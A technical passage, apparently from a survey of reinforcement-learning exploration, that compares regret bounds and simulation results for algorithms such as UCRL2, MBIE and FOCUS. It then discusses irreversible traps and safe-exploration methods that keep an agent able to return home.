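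MVP's regret has the best possible order for any number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, which are large here. The bound is a constant times √(SAH³K · ln⁵(SAHK/δ)). Even if the constant were 1, with δ = 0.05 the bound in the example would not fall below the total reward until about 120 billion episodes. The result therefore gives an operator no usable guarantee after 2,000 episodes, although it does settle how the unavoidable regret grows with S, A, H and K.

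### FOCUS

Zamir and colleagues brought the bonus from MVP and the clipping from SCAL to learning without resets. Their algorithm is called FOCUS, for "Fully Optimizing Clipped UCB Solver", where UCB means upper confidence bound. It doesn't search a confidence set for a favourable model or estimate differences in value. It plans with discounted rewards and solves

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ[Σ p̂(s′)V(s′) + b(s, a)],

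where V(s′) is the highest Q value in s′, cut down to at most H above the lowest such value in any state. (H is now a limit on the span, not the length of an episode.) The bonus b(s, a) is the larger of

4√(v · L/N) and 32 · H · L/N,

where N is the number of trials, v is the variance of V under the observed frequencies, and L = ln(9S²AT/δ). The agent takes the action with the highest Q value and recomputes the table whenever a pair's count reaches a power of two.

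For average rewards, FOCUS sets γ to 1 − 1/T, so rewards keep much of their weight over the whole run. The proof first bounds the regret against discounted values. Switching to average rewards then adds at most twice the bias span, which is 4 in the running example.

Earlier algorithms of this type did one round of value iteration per step, which works badly when γ is this close to 1. For a run of 20,000 steps, the values start at 20,000 and each round removes only 1/20,000 of the excess, so about 37% of it would remain at the end. Each time FOCUS plans, it repeats the rounds until the values converge, so its estimates reflect all the data it has used. Zamir and colleagues consider this essential to their bound.

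If the agent knows the span and sets H to twice that figure, the regret is of order

√(SA · Var) + Γ · span · SA,

up to logarithms. Var is the sum of the variances along the agent's path. Since Var is at most of order span × T, the regret is at most √(span · SAT) + span · S²A, and the burn-in is span · S³A. With a span of 2 and S = A = 10, this is 20,000 steps.

An agent that does not know the span can set H to √(T/(S³A)), the largest limit that keeps the second term within √(SAT). The guarantee applies once H exceeds the true span. The corollary gives this burn-in as span² · S³A steps, which is 40,000 in the example. On a strict reading, the theorem behind the corollary requires H to be at least twice the span, which takes 160,000 steps.

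The table compares the bounds for learning without resets, leaving out constants and logarithms. "Never" means the bound does not reach √(span · SAT) in every MDP, however long the run.

| Algorithm | Main term of the regret bound | Must know the span | Efficient to compute | Burn-in | Burn-in for span 2, S = A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | No | Yes | Never | – |
| REGAL | span · S√(AT) | Yes | No | Never | – |
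| SCAL | span · S√(AT) | Yes | Yes | Never | – |
| KL-UCRL | √(ST · Σ V(s, a)) + D√T | No | Yes | Never | – |
| UCRL2B | √(DΓSAT) | No | Yes | Never | – |
| EBF | √(span · SAT) | Yes | No | span³S¹²A³, plus smaller terms | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span · SAT) | No | Yes | span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ | 10⁶³ |
| FOCUS, known span | √(SA · Var) | Yes | Yes | span · S³A | 20,000 |
| FOCUS, unknown span | √(span · SAT) | No | Yes | span² · S³A | 40,000 |

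The last column is useful for comparing algorithms but not for predicting when one of them will start to perform well. In a run of 20,000 steps, FOCUS can try each of the 100 pairs about 200 times. With δ = 0.05 and H = 4, the bonus for a pair with 200 trials is at least 14, seven times the true span, so the algorithm has still learned almost nothing. The bonus falls below 1, the largest possible reward for a step, only after about 3,200 trials, or 320,000 steps if the agent tries all pairs equally often, which is still far fewer than 10⁶³.

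FOCUS also assumes the rewards are known, whereas UCRL2 estimates them. Estimating random rewards would add regret of order √(SAT). This is no larger than the main term when the span is at least 1 and transitions are random, but it would matter a lot in a deterministic MDP.

### The price of not knowing the span

FOCUS takes longer to reach the best rate when it doesn't know the span. Zamir and colleagues use two MDPs that an agent can hardly tell apart to prove that not knowing the span causes a similar delay for any algorithm.

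A workshop earns 0.5 a day from regular customers. On any day, the owner can instead look for a big client who pays 1 a day. Looking earns nothing that day and succeeds with probability 1/100. If the client stays for good, the owner should look until one turns up, and the bias span is 100. If the client leaves after a day, looking is a waste of time, and the bias span is 0.5.

In the first world, an owner who never looks for a client loses 0.5 a day forever. Finding a client takes about 100 days, and the owner can't tell which world this is until then. In the second world, the owner loses about 50 by searching and gains nothing. An owner who knew that the span was at most 0.5 could rule out the first world from the start and never look.

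The proof replaces 100 with a number B that grows in proportion to √T. Suppose an algorithm that doesn't know the span has a regret bound of order √(span · T) + span^α, with α below 2 and S and A treated as constants. In the first world this bound is well below T for long runs, so the algorithm has to search for the client. The search adds regret of order √T in the second world, where the span is only 0.5. With a suitable choice of B, this exceeds the algorithm's bound there, which is a contradiction. If α is 2, the contradiction disappears, because span² is then of order T in the first world and the algorithm can meet its bound without searching. An algorithm that doesn't know the span therefore needs a second term of order span² in its bound, and FOCUS matches this.

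The penalty for not knowing the span comes from having to learn along a single path. Zamir and colleagues note that with a simulator that lets the agent sample any action in any state, recent methods need no more data when the span is unknown. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* finds that the penalty affects even the long-run growth rate of regret in a related problem, a set of slot machines (arms) whose payouts depend on hidden, changing states. If the agent knows an upper bound on the arms' bias spans, its regret can grow as ln T. Without that knowledge, the regret of any algorithm that learns all such problems must eventually grow faster than ln T.

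Even with a known span, an agent needs some time before it can do well. Zamir and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is an MDP with diameter at most D in which the expected regret is at least T/4 for the first DSA/32 steps. The second term of the regret must therefore be at least of order span · SA. The corresponding term for FOCUS is of order span · S²A, and its designers conjecture that the extra factor of S can be removed. This would cut the burn-in in the example from 20,000 steps to 200, again ignoring constants. The designers do not expect MVP's way of removing such a factor to carry over, because it relies on separate transition probabilities for each step of an episode.

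### When the problem is easier than the worst case

All these rates describe the hardest MDP of a given size. FOCUS's bound also shrinks when the transitions are less random. In a deterministic MDP, taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so Var is zero and Γ is 1. The bound is then of order span · SA, or 200 in the example, and apart from logarithms it does not grow with the length of the run. KL-UCRL's bound also depends on variance, but its second term, D√T, grows with the length of the run even in a deterministic MDP.

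Sometimes the old algorithm performs much better than its bound guarantees. Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, study a processor that works through a queue of jobs with deadlines. The agent sets the processor's speed, balancing energy use against missed deadlines. The states are the possible queue lengths. A full queue is so unlikely that, with S states, the diameter is at least of order S^(S−2), which is 100 million for ten states. Learning would therefore seem infeasible if its difficulty were judged by the diameter.

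Anselmi and colleagues make two small changes to UCRL2 for a queueing problem. They give the algorithm the set of possible transitions, and they drop the factor √S from the confidence radius. They then prove a regret bound whose main term, which dominates in long runs, grows as √T but depends on neither the diameter nor the number of states, so a larger buffer does not raise it. The queue is rarely long under any policy, so the agent loses almost nothing by knowing very little about long queues. Neighbouring queue lengths also differ only slightly in value, so a mistake about the next state adds little regret.

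## Setting the constants: what simulations of small problems show

Researchers often shrink an algorithm's constants when they run it, since it can do much better than its bound. The confidence radii in the proofs are wide because they have to hold for every MDP and every trial count at once, and an agent that uses them keeps trying actions long after there is evidence against them. With narrower radii, the agent settles on a policy sooner, but the proof no longer applies and the policy may be wrong. Researchers usually choose the width by simulating small problems whose best policy is known.

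### RiverSwim and SixArms

RiverSwim has six states in a row. Swimming downstream always works, and the lowest state gives a reward of 5 per step. Swimming upstream moves the agent up 30% of the time and lets it slip back 10% of the time, but the highest state gives a reward of 10,000. An agent that always swims upstream gets from the bottom to the top in about 23 steps. One that chooses each direction with equal probability needs about 2,300. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise acts at random. Once it has found the small reward, it keeps swimming back to it, so if it acts at random on 10% of steps, it needs about 1.1 billion steps on average to reach the top.

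SixArms has a central state with six slot machines, or arms. Winning on an arm takes the agent to that arm's room, where the right action earns a reward at every step. The arms' win probabilities range from 1 down to 0.01, and the rooms' rewards range from 50 up to 6,000. The arm that wins least often leads to the room with the largest reward. When an ε-greedy agent with the same 10% exploration rate prefers another arm, each choice in the central state has a 1 in 6,000 chance of leading to that room.

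Szita and Lőrincz report a similar failure in a maze of 50 by 50 squares, with a reward of 1,000 in the far corner and rewards of 500 in two nearer ones. An ε-greedy learner found the larger reward in none of 20 runs when 20% of its actions were random, and in four runs when 40% were.

### MBIE with tuned intervals

Strehl and Littman compared MBIE and MBIE-EB with R-max and E3 on both problems, over 5,000 steps with γ = 0.95. They searched a broad range of constants for each algorithm and reported the best. The table compares their choices with the values that the proofs would require for δ = 0.05, given that no state-action pair can have more than 5,000 trials. Dividing each constant by √n gives the width after n trials. The reward interval and bonus are in units of the largest reward.

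| Constant | RiverSwim, proof | RiverSwim, tuned | SixArms, proof | SixArms, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBIE, reward interval | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| MBIE, transition radius | 6.1 | 0 | 6.4 | 0.08 |
| MBIE-EB, bonus | 54 | 0.4 | 56 | 0.8 |

In RiverSwim the best transition radius was zero, so the tuned agent treated the observed frequencies as exact. With the proof's radius, an agent that had swum downstream from the bottom 1,000 times would still plan as if the next attempt had a 10% chance of landing at the top. Strehl and Littman also dropped the limit m on the number of trials. They say the limit is mainly useful for the analysis, and that a very large or infinite m improves performance if computing time doesn't matter.

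Szita and Lőrincz report average total rewards, in millions, over 1,000 runs, with 95% confidence intervals. They include their own algorithm, OIM ("optimistic initial model"), which starts as if every action had once led to an imaginary state with very high reward. This imagined experience carries less weight as real data accumulate.

| Algorithm | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| E3 | 3.02 ± 0.03 | 1.6 ± 0.2 |
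| R-max | 3.01 ± 0.04 | 2.8 ± 0.3 |
| MBIE | 3.17 ± 0.02 | 9.2 ± 0.6 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.09 ± 0.02 | 9.5 ± 0.6 |
| OIM | 3.20 ± 0.02 | 10.0 ± 0.7 |

The algorithms perform similarly on RiverSwim. MBIE's small lead over MBIE-EB is also hard to interpret, because MBIE with a transition radius of zero is the same algorithm as MBIE-EB with a bonus constant of 0.3. If the totals are from the tuned settings, the difference must come from the search grid or the implementation.

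On SixArms, MBIE earned more than three times as much reward as R-max. R-max did best with m = 6, but there is a 94% chance that the first six pulls of the best arm all fail, and R-max from then on treats that arm as one that never wins. A 95% chance of seeing at least one win requires m = 298. With that setting, R-max could need 298 trials of each of the 42 state-action pairs, or about 12,500 steps, and a run lasts only 5,000. MBIE avoids this dilemma because it can drop a poor action early and keep trying a promising one.

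MBIE's total is still only about a third of the 29 million that an agent could expect if it knew which arm to pull. Part of the shortfall arises because the algorithms maximise discounted reward, while the tables count undiscounted reward. With γ = 0.95, returning to the centre to try for the best room has a discounted value of about 18,200, so an agent does better by that measure to stay in any room that gives a reward of more than about 910 per step.

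OIM performed best on RiverSwim with the reward in its paradise state set to 2,000 per step, a fifth of the top state's actual reward. But its convergence theorem requires this setting to be far above the true maximum.

### How much tuning MBIE needs

The best constant depends on the problem, and searching for it takes experience that isn't counted in the reward totals. Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, first screened each setting with 100 runs of 25,000 steps. Those 2.5 million steps per setting are feasible in a simulator but not on a factory machine.

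Their algorithm, V-MAX, aims to make the search unnecessary. Like R-max it has a parameter m, but it uses its data from the first trial. After n trials it values an action at

(n/m) × (value according to the data) + (1 − n/m) × (highest possible value),

so it assumes that only the remaining m − n trials will go perfectly. Rao and Whiteson prove the same bound on mistakes as for R-max.

They then averaged 1,000 runs of 25,000 steps on SixArms and on a new problem, Anchor. In three of Anchor's four states, the agent can collect a moderate reward by staying or give it up for a small chance of moving to the fourth, which gives a reward of 100 per step. On SixArms, V-MAX and MBIE earned about the same, but MBIE needed a carefully chosen constant, while any sufficiently large m worked for V-MAX. On Anchor, V-MAX earned substantially more, and MBIE spent longer collecting the moderate rewards.

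Rao and Whiteson tested MBIE-EB, which they call MBIE, so their result is not direct evidence about the version with confidence balls. The tests also favour V-MAX in one respect, because in both problems the best action gives the highest possible reward and leaves the agent in the same state. V-MAX's formula keeps the value of such an action at the maximum however large m is, so once the agent has found it, it never switches to another. If the operator set the highest possible reward too high, the value of the best action would fall with each trial, and a large m would send the agent back to inferior actions for much of the run.

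The study also included Szita and Szepesvári's modified R-max, which did worst on SixArms despite having the best bound on mistakes of the four algorithms. It replaces its estimates whenever a fresh batch of m trials gives a lower value, so a single batch without a win can make it stop choosing the best arm. Preventing this requires a larger m and more exploration at the start.

### UCRL2 against its successors

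Tossou and colleagues tested UCRL2, KL-UCRL and their own UCRL-V with δ = 0.05, over 2²⁴ steps (about 16.8 million) and 40 trials per problem. They also ran TSDE, which draws its model at random. They shuffled the numbering of states and actions in every trial so that tie-breaking order could not favor any algorithm.

One problem had two slot machines, one that always paid 0.8 and one that paid 1/64 more on average. UCRL-V had the lowest regret. Its intervals use the observed variance, which is zero for the constant machine, while UCRL2's intervals are equally wide for both machines. On RiverSwim, with the rewards changed to 0.208 and 0.5, UCRL-V again beat UCRL2 and KL-UCRL, but TSDE beat all three.

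The hardest problem was GameOfSkill, a chain of 20 states. The reward is 0.8 per step at the left end and 0.9 at the right end. Moving left always works, but moving right succeeds only one time in 25, so the full climb takes 475 steps on average. The agent gives up about 400 in reward during the climb and needs roughly 4,000 steps at the right end to make up the loss. In a second version, one step left sends the agent back to the left end. UCRL-V learned both versions in reasonable time, and KL-UCRL took much longer. UCRL2 had not finished learning when the run ended. This is consistent with its proof, in which the bound on the loss from transition errors stays above 1 per step until a state-action pair has been tried about 1.3 billion times.

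Tossou and colleagues conclude that UCRL-V is strictly better than its rivals, but TSDE beat it on RiverSwim. They also cite a test of how regret grows with the diameter D and the number of states S as evidence for their claimed √(DS) rate. In that test D grew as the square of S, so regret proportional to S^1.5, with no dependence on D, would have given the same curve.

A better regret bound does not always mean lower regret in simulations of small problems. For example, Boone and Zhang's planning step hardly changed the regret on RiverSwim.

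### Drawing a model at random

Posterior sampling uses a randomly drawn model instead of the most favourable plausible one. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over MDPs, and updates it with the data it collects. It then draws one MDP from the updated distribution, follows the best policy for that MDP for a while, and draws again. The values of actions with little data vary a lot from draw to draw, so these actions sometimes look best and the agent tries them.

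After the factory machine's 100 runs at full speed, with a prior that counts as one extra observation of each outcome, the average next-state value in a posterior draw is typically 7.4, give or take 0.3. MBIE's optimistic value of 8.77 is four standard deviations higher. In the earlier comparison with half speed, which had averaged 8.0 over 1,000 runs, the optimistic agent ran the machine at full speed about 145 more times. A posterior sampler would choose full speed in about one draw in twenty.

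Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy argued for posterior sampling in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2017). Their main objection is to rectangular confidence sets, which allow the estimates for every state-action pair to err in the agent's favour at once. If a plan passes through 25 pairs whose estimates have independent errors of about 1, the total error is typically about 5, but a rectangular set allows 25. A set of the right shape would exclude such coincidences, but planning with it would be intractable. A random draw from the posterior excludes them automatically, and the agent only has to solve one ordinary MDP. They reported that posterior sampling far outperformed UCRL2 in simulations. For learning in episodes of H steps, they also proved a regret bound of order H√(SAT), which improves on the best earlier bound by a factor of √S.

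The statistical part of this argument is now much weaker. UCBVI, MVP and FOCUS are optimistic and computationally efficient, and they reach the best possible rate by using bonuses instead of confidence balls. Posterior sampling has weaker guarantees. Osband and Van Roy bound the Bayesian regret, which is an average over MDPs drawn from the prior, so their bound guarantees little for an MDP that the prior makes improbable. Boone and Zhang note that most later results have the same limitation. They name Agrawal and Jia (2023) as the exception, who combine sampling with optimism and bound the regret for each MDP. Boone and Zhang give that bound as S√(DAT) in one place and DS√(AT) in another, and both exceed the lower bound.

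TSDE, a posterior sampling algorithm, does well on some problems and fails on others. Much of its lead on RiverSwim came from the first 1,000 steps, when it moved quickly to the region that looked good. In GameOfSkill it also moved quickly to the region that looked good, but that region was the worst one, and it did not recover in 16.8 million steps. Tossou and colleagues used a single prior, so the failure may be due to that prior rather than to posterior sampling in general.

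### Diagnosing a run

When an agent collects little reward, its log often contains the reason. The most useful entries are the number of times the agent tried each state-action pair, the confidence radii, and the times when the policy changed.

If the agent tries all actions about equally often and every optimistic value is near the maximum, its confidence sets probably exclude nothing. They certainly exclude nothing if their L1 radius is 2 or more. On RiverSwim, UCRL2's radius falls below 2 only after about 270 trials of a state-action pair, so reaching that point for all 12 pairs takes over 3,000 steps. Ruling out impossible transitions or using variance-based intervals can help without giving up the guarantee. Smaller constants also help, but the guarantee no longer holds.

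An agent that replans at every step may switch policies constantly because it heads for whichever distant state currently has the widest interval. Making it keep each policy for longer fixes this. With UCRL2's doubling rule, a 5,000-step run of RiverSwim can have at most 140 episodes, so more than that means a programming error. If the agent still switches when all its visit counts are large, the policies may be almost equally good, and switching then does little harm unless moving between them loses a lot of reward. If one policy is clearly better, the environment may have changed, and the operator can check this by comparing early and late data.

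Early settling is harder to see, since an agent that has settled on a poor policy looks like one that has finished learning. In simulation, the operator can repeat the run with different random seeds and look at the individual totals. R-max's interval on SixArms implies a standard deviation of about 4.1 million around a mean of 2.8 million, which suggests that a few runs found a good room and most did not. In a single run, the warning sign is an action that the agent abandoned after few trials. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome of probability p at least once, the agent needs about 3/p trials, so ten failures are far too few to rule out an arm that wins one time in a hundred. The operator can also check the discount factor, since staying with the current policy may be optimal under it.

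### Why good results don't replace a bound

A regret bound covers every MDP of a given size, including those built to make the algorithm perform badly. In the MDPs behind the lower bound, the advantage of the best action shrinks as the run gets longer, whereas in RiverSwim the larger reward is 2,000 times the smaller one however long the run is. Forty runs without a failure are also too few to confirm a guarantee that the failure rate is at most 5%, because they are compatible with a rate of 7%.

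A simulation can refute a claim that a setting is safe everywhere, and a very small one is enough for MBIE's tuned reward constant of 0.3. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and another always gives 0.31. In half of all runs, the first pull of the better arm gives 0. Its upper limit is then 0.3, so the agent never pulls it again and loses an average of 0.19 per step. With the proof's constant of 2.8, the upper limit would be 2.8, and the agent would try the arm again.

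## When exploration does harm that cannot be undone

UCRL2's regret bound is proportional to the diameter D, so it guarantees nothing unless D is finite. A finite diameter makes every mistake reversible, because some policy always leads back to the best state. The guarantee can therefore cover a machine that is slow to restart, but not one that the operator can wreck beyond repair.

A wrecked machine is an example of a trap, a state or group of states from which the agent can no longer earn as much reward as it otherwise could have. Traps are common outside simulations. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a robot helicopter cannot recover by itself from a crash, and that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them properly.

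Jaksch and colleagues explicitly assume that the MDP has a finite diameter D. They consider this necessary for any interesting regret bound because a learner that tries inferior actions may end up in a bad part of the MDP and need D steps to get out. Newer bounds based on the bias span allow some states to which the agent can never return, but they still require the best achievable average reward to be the same from every state. This excludes traps that permanently lower the average reward the agent can achieve.

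### Two worlds that look alike

A small example shows why every algorithm needs such an assumption. An agent starts in front of two doors, and whichever one it takes locks behind it. One door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, starting with the step through the door, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the first world the left door leads to the reward of 1, and in the second world the right door does.

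At the start the agent has no data, so it takes the left door with the same probability p in both worlds. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives exactly T/2 in both worlds. Better statistical methods cannot lower this bound, because the agent's first useful observation comes after the door has locked.

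Suppose the agent can also wait outside for a reward of 0.9 per step. Waiting reveals nothing about the doors, but an agent that waits forever has a regret of 0.1T in either world. This is the best possible guarantee, because a step behind a door earns only 0.5 on average across the two worlds. An optimistic agent gives up this guarantee because, once it knows that waiting earns less than 1, it goes through a door that might earn 1. In one of the two worlds, it then loses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

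Strehl and Littman describe a similar first choice, between a set of states with generally large rewards and a set with generally small ones. They call it unfair to penalise a learner for choosing wrongly. This is reasonable when comparing algorithms, since none of them had the information to choose correctly, but the operator still bears the loss.

### Measures that ignore the trap

Sample complexity, the measure used for MBIE, avoids this penalty because it measures the agent's performance from its current state. Taking the wrong door counts as at most one mistake, since every policy earns nothing from then on.

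Another such measure is γ-regret, which Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, define as

γ-regret(T) = Σ [(1 − γ)V*(sₜ) − rₜ].

The factor 1 − γ turns the optimal discounted value of the current state into a reward per step. If the agent takes the wrong door, the first step adds 1 − 0 = 1 to the γ-regret and every later step adds 0 − 0 = 0. After a million steps, the γ-regret is 1, while the ordinary regret is a million.

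Liu and Su were addressing a different problem, that of a short time budget. In their example, a poor region and a rich one lie N steps apart, and every step between them has a reward of −1. An agent with fewer than N steps left should stay in the poor region, but average-reward regret penalises it for doing so. γ-regret accounts for the limited time, and its bounds need no assumption about which states can be reached from others. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) improved both the upper and lower bounds. Under Liu and Su's definition, the best possible rate is √(SAT/(1 − γ)), up to logarithmic factors.

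These bounds hold in MDPs with traps because the benchmark is the best value achievable from the agent's current state, which drops when the agent enters a trap. A discount factor closer to 1 does not change this, because in the limit γ-regret compares the agent with the best average reward from its current state, which is still 0 behind the wrong door. He et al. acknowledge that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck there, so neither γ-regret nor sample complexity can ensure that it learns a good policy. They call this the fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

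The missing loss is easy to write down. If the benchmark stays at the starting state s₁, the total loss is

T(1 − γ)V*(s₁) − Σ rₜ = Σ (1 − γ)[V*(s₁) − V*(sₜ)] + γ-regret(T).

The first sum on the right measures how far the agent's prospects have fallen since the start. If the agent goes through the wrong door, this sum is T − 1. If the diameter D is finite, the values of two states never differ by more than D, so the sum is small when γ is close to 1. Algorithms such as FOCUS can therefore use γ-regret to bound ordinary regret. Anyone who uses γ-regret as a safety measure where traps are possible also has to track V*(sₜ). This is straightforward in a simulator with a known model. It is harder on a real machine, because the agent's own estimates of V* are deliberately too high, especially for states it has rarely visited.

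### Why optimistic agents find traps

An optimistic agent gives an untried action the highest possible value, even if that action is fatal. Suppose a machine earns 0.8 per step in normal operation and has a lever that destroys it. With γ = 0.9, normal operation is worth 8, but MBIE values the untried lever at the maximum of 10. Once the agent has good enough estimates for its other actions, it pulls the lever. The new data correct the estimate only after the machine has been destroyed.

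An optimistic agent also reaches distant dangers sooner. It gets to the end of the twenty-step corridor much faster than an agent that acts at random, whether the last door leads to a reward or a lift shaft.

A small risk can be just as destructive if the agent keeps taking it. If each pull destroys the machine with probability 1/1,000, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 690 pulls. MBIE may stop pulling the lever for good, but UCRL2's confidence sets widen again over time, so a UCRL2 agent occasionally returns to it. In an unlimited run, these pulls eventually destroy the machine.

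### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a similar result for a much wider class of problems. Their agents must handle any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time or have no finite list of states. On the paper's scale, a value of 1 means receiving the maximum reward forever.

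An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment, the gap between its policy's value and the best value still achievable shrinks to zero with probability 1. This standard is lenient because an agent in a trap can still meet it by acting as well as the trap allows. Sublinear regret is harder to achieve because it compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning.

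The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Then, with probability 1, any event you care to name either happens to the agent or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would bring the event about with at least some constant probability ε. The main step is to show that the agent must try every plan without end:

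1. Suppose the agent carries out a one-step plan only n times, although the situation for it keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until attempt n + 1 and gives the maximum reward forever after. A computer could calculate its probabilities too, so the agent must also be asymptotically optimal there.
3. The agent never makes attempt n + 1, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second one, the value of its policy stays below 1, even though a single action would have raised it to 1 each time the situation recurred.
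4. The gap therefore does not close, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal.

The argument extends by induction to plans of several steps. If each attempt at such a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the chance of survival is below 1% after 459 attempts.

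The agent avoids destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that cannot reach any state of destruction has usually lost much of its power to act. This is the most doubtful part of their interpretation. A guard rail can also make a fatal fall inaccessible, and they concede that destruction could become inaccessible without the agent being incapacitated. The theorem does not depend on the label. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average over time.

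The theorem also gives no time scale, so an agent could work usefully for centuries before its end, and it relies on a very demanding standard. In the proof's second environment, one more leap off a cliff brings high reward forever, and the argument doesn't apply if the designer excludes such environments in advance. MBIE and UCRL2 do exclude them by assuming a finite MDP, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. However, Cohen and colleagues regard it as well known that agents with sublinear regret in MDPs without traps will fall into traps in MDPs that have them.

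An agent that weighs the expected benefit of exploring can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always earns 0.5, while another earns nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that this date will never come. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still earns nothing, its belief that the date will never come rises to at least 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent gives up. It may never find a better action, but giving up may be the right decision if the action is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, which a later section covers.

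### States the agent can never reach

The diameter can also be infinite without any danger, when the list of states includes some that the agent can never enter. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of Mountain Car, a standard test problem whose states are all combinations of a car's position and velocity. The car can never be at the left edge and already moving right, because it would have had to start from beyond the edge. UCRL2 never rules such states out, so it keeps trying to reach them and its regret grows in proportion to T.

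Their algorithm, TUCRL, cuts this search short. If the agent has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t, the algorithm assumes that this action cannot lead from that state to a never-visited one. With ten states and ten actions, the threshold is 100 trials at step one million. Because the threshold rises over time, the algorithm later allows these transitions again, in case they are possible but rare. The main term of the regret bound is of order D√(ΓSAT), up to logarithmic factors, where D, Γ and S refer only to the states the agent can reach.

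Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on a taxi problem in which 100 of the 500 states are unreachable. TUCRL learned the task, while the regret of the same algorithm without truncation grew linearly. With the unreachable states removed, the two versions performed about equally well. The researchers had shrunk the confidence intervals to 1% of their theoretical width, so the test illustrates the idea without confirming the bound.

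Each repeated check can send the agent exploring for a whole episode, so TUCRL's regret keeps growing as √T, rather than ln T, when some states are unreachable. Fruit and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret grows only as ln T when a rewarding state is unreachable must have linear regret for a time exponential in D when that state is reachable but takes D steps to find. For D = 20, e^D is about 485 million steps.

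TUCRL does not protect against traps. Its guarantee holds only if the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach.

A time limit on bad policies is not enough to prevent irreversible harm either. In *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020) study tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and some policies never do. Their algorithm stops a policy that takes too long and switches to one designed to reach the goal quickly. This gets an agent out of a loop, but the main result assumes that the goal is reachable from every state. The researchers also describe variants that relax this assumption.

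### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict exploration to policies designed to let the agent return to a home state. The agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible models of the world. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time. An exploration policy is "δ-safe" if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief and the recall time. A novice helicopter pilot follows a similar rule by staying low enough that the helicopter would land safely if shut down.

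The definition requires one return policy for all the possible models. It isn't enough for each model to contain a way home, because if the route is on the left in half of the models and on the right in the other half, the agent may not know which one to take. A list of safe states and actions isn't enough either, because safety can depend on how often the agent uses them.

Planning with the average model fails too. Suppose the door home either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the door half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually, but its true probability of getting home is one half.

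Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. If a move either always works or never works, and p is the probability that it works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). For the door this is 1/2 per push, so the estimated chance v of getting home satisfies

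v = −1/2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × v,

which gives v = 0. This estimate is too low, but it errs on the safe side.

The agent first computes the best return policy under these penalties. It then looks for the policy that earns the most reward and exploration bonus while keeping the estimated chance of return at δ or higher. The method works with most algorithms that rely on an exploration bonus, so it can restrain an optimistic agent without replacing its way of exploring.

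In one experiment, an agent moves over a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares. A version of R-max without the safety condition soon jumped into pits and got stuck. On randomly generated grids, agents with the condition explored more of the map than agents without it.

A second experiment simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

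| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety condition quickly got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that applied the 98% condition to the average model did as badly. Safety therefore helped exploration up to a point, although a looser condition let the rover learn more. The figures come from a single site and measure how much the rovers learned, not how often they got stuck.

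The safety level may also be a weaker guarantee than it seems. As printed, the algorithm makes the agent's current state its new home before every action. The permitted risk then applies again each time the agent plans, so it can add up over a long run. With fifty independent risks of 2%, the chance of avoiding them all is only 36%.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduces SafeMDP, a later method for deterministic MDPs that gives similar guarantees of return with less computation. The agent starts from a few states known to be safe and uses a statistical model to predict which others are safe before visiting them.

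Both methods depend on information about places the agent has not yet visited. The Mars rover can get it by measuring a slope from a distance. An agent that keeps separate counts for every state-action pair has no information about an untried action, so a strict safety level would keep it where it started. An agent following the rule at the two locking doors would wait if it could, but the rule gives it no basis for choosing a door if it had to.

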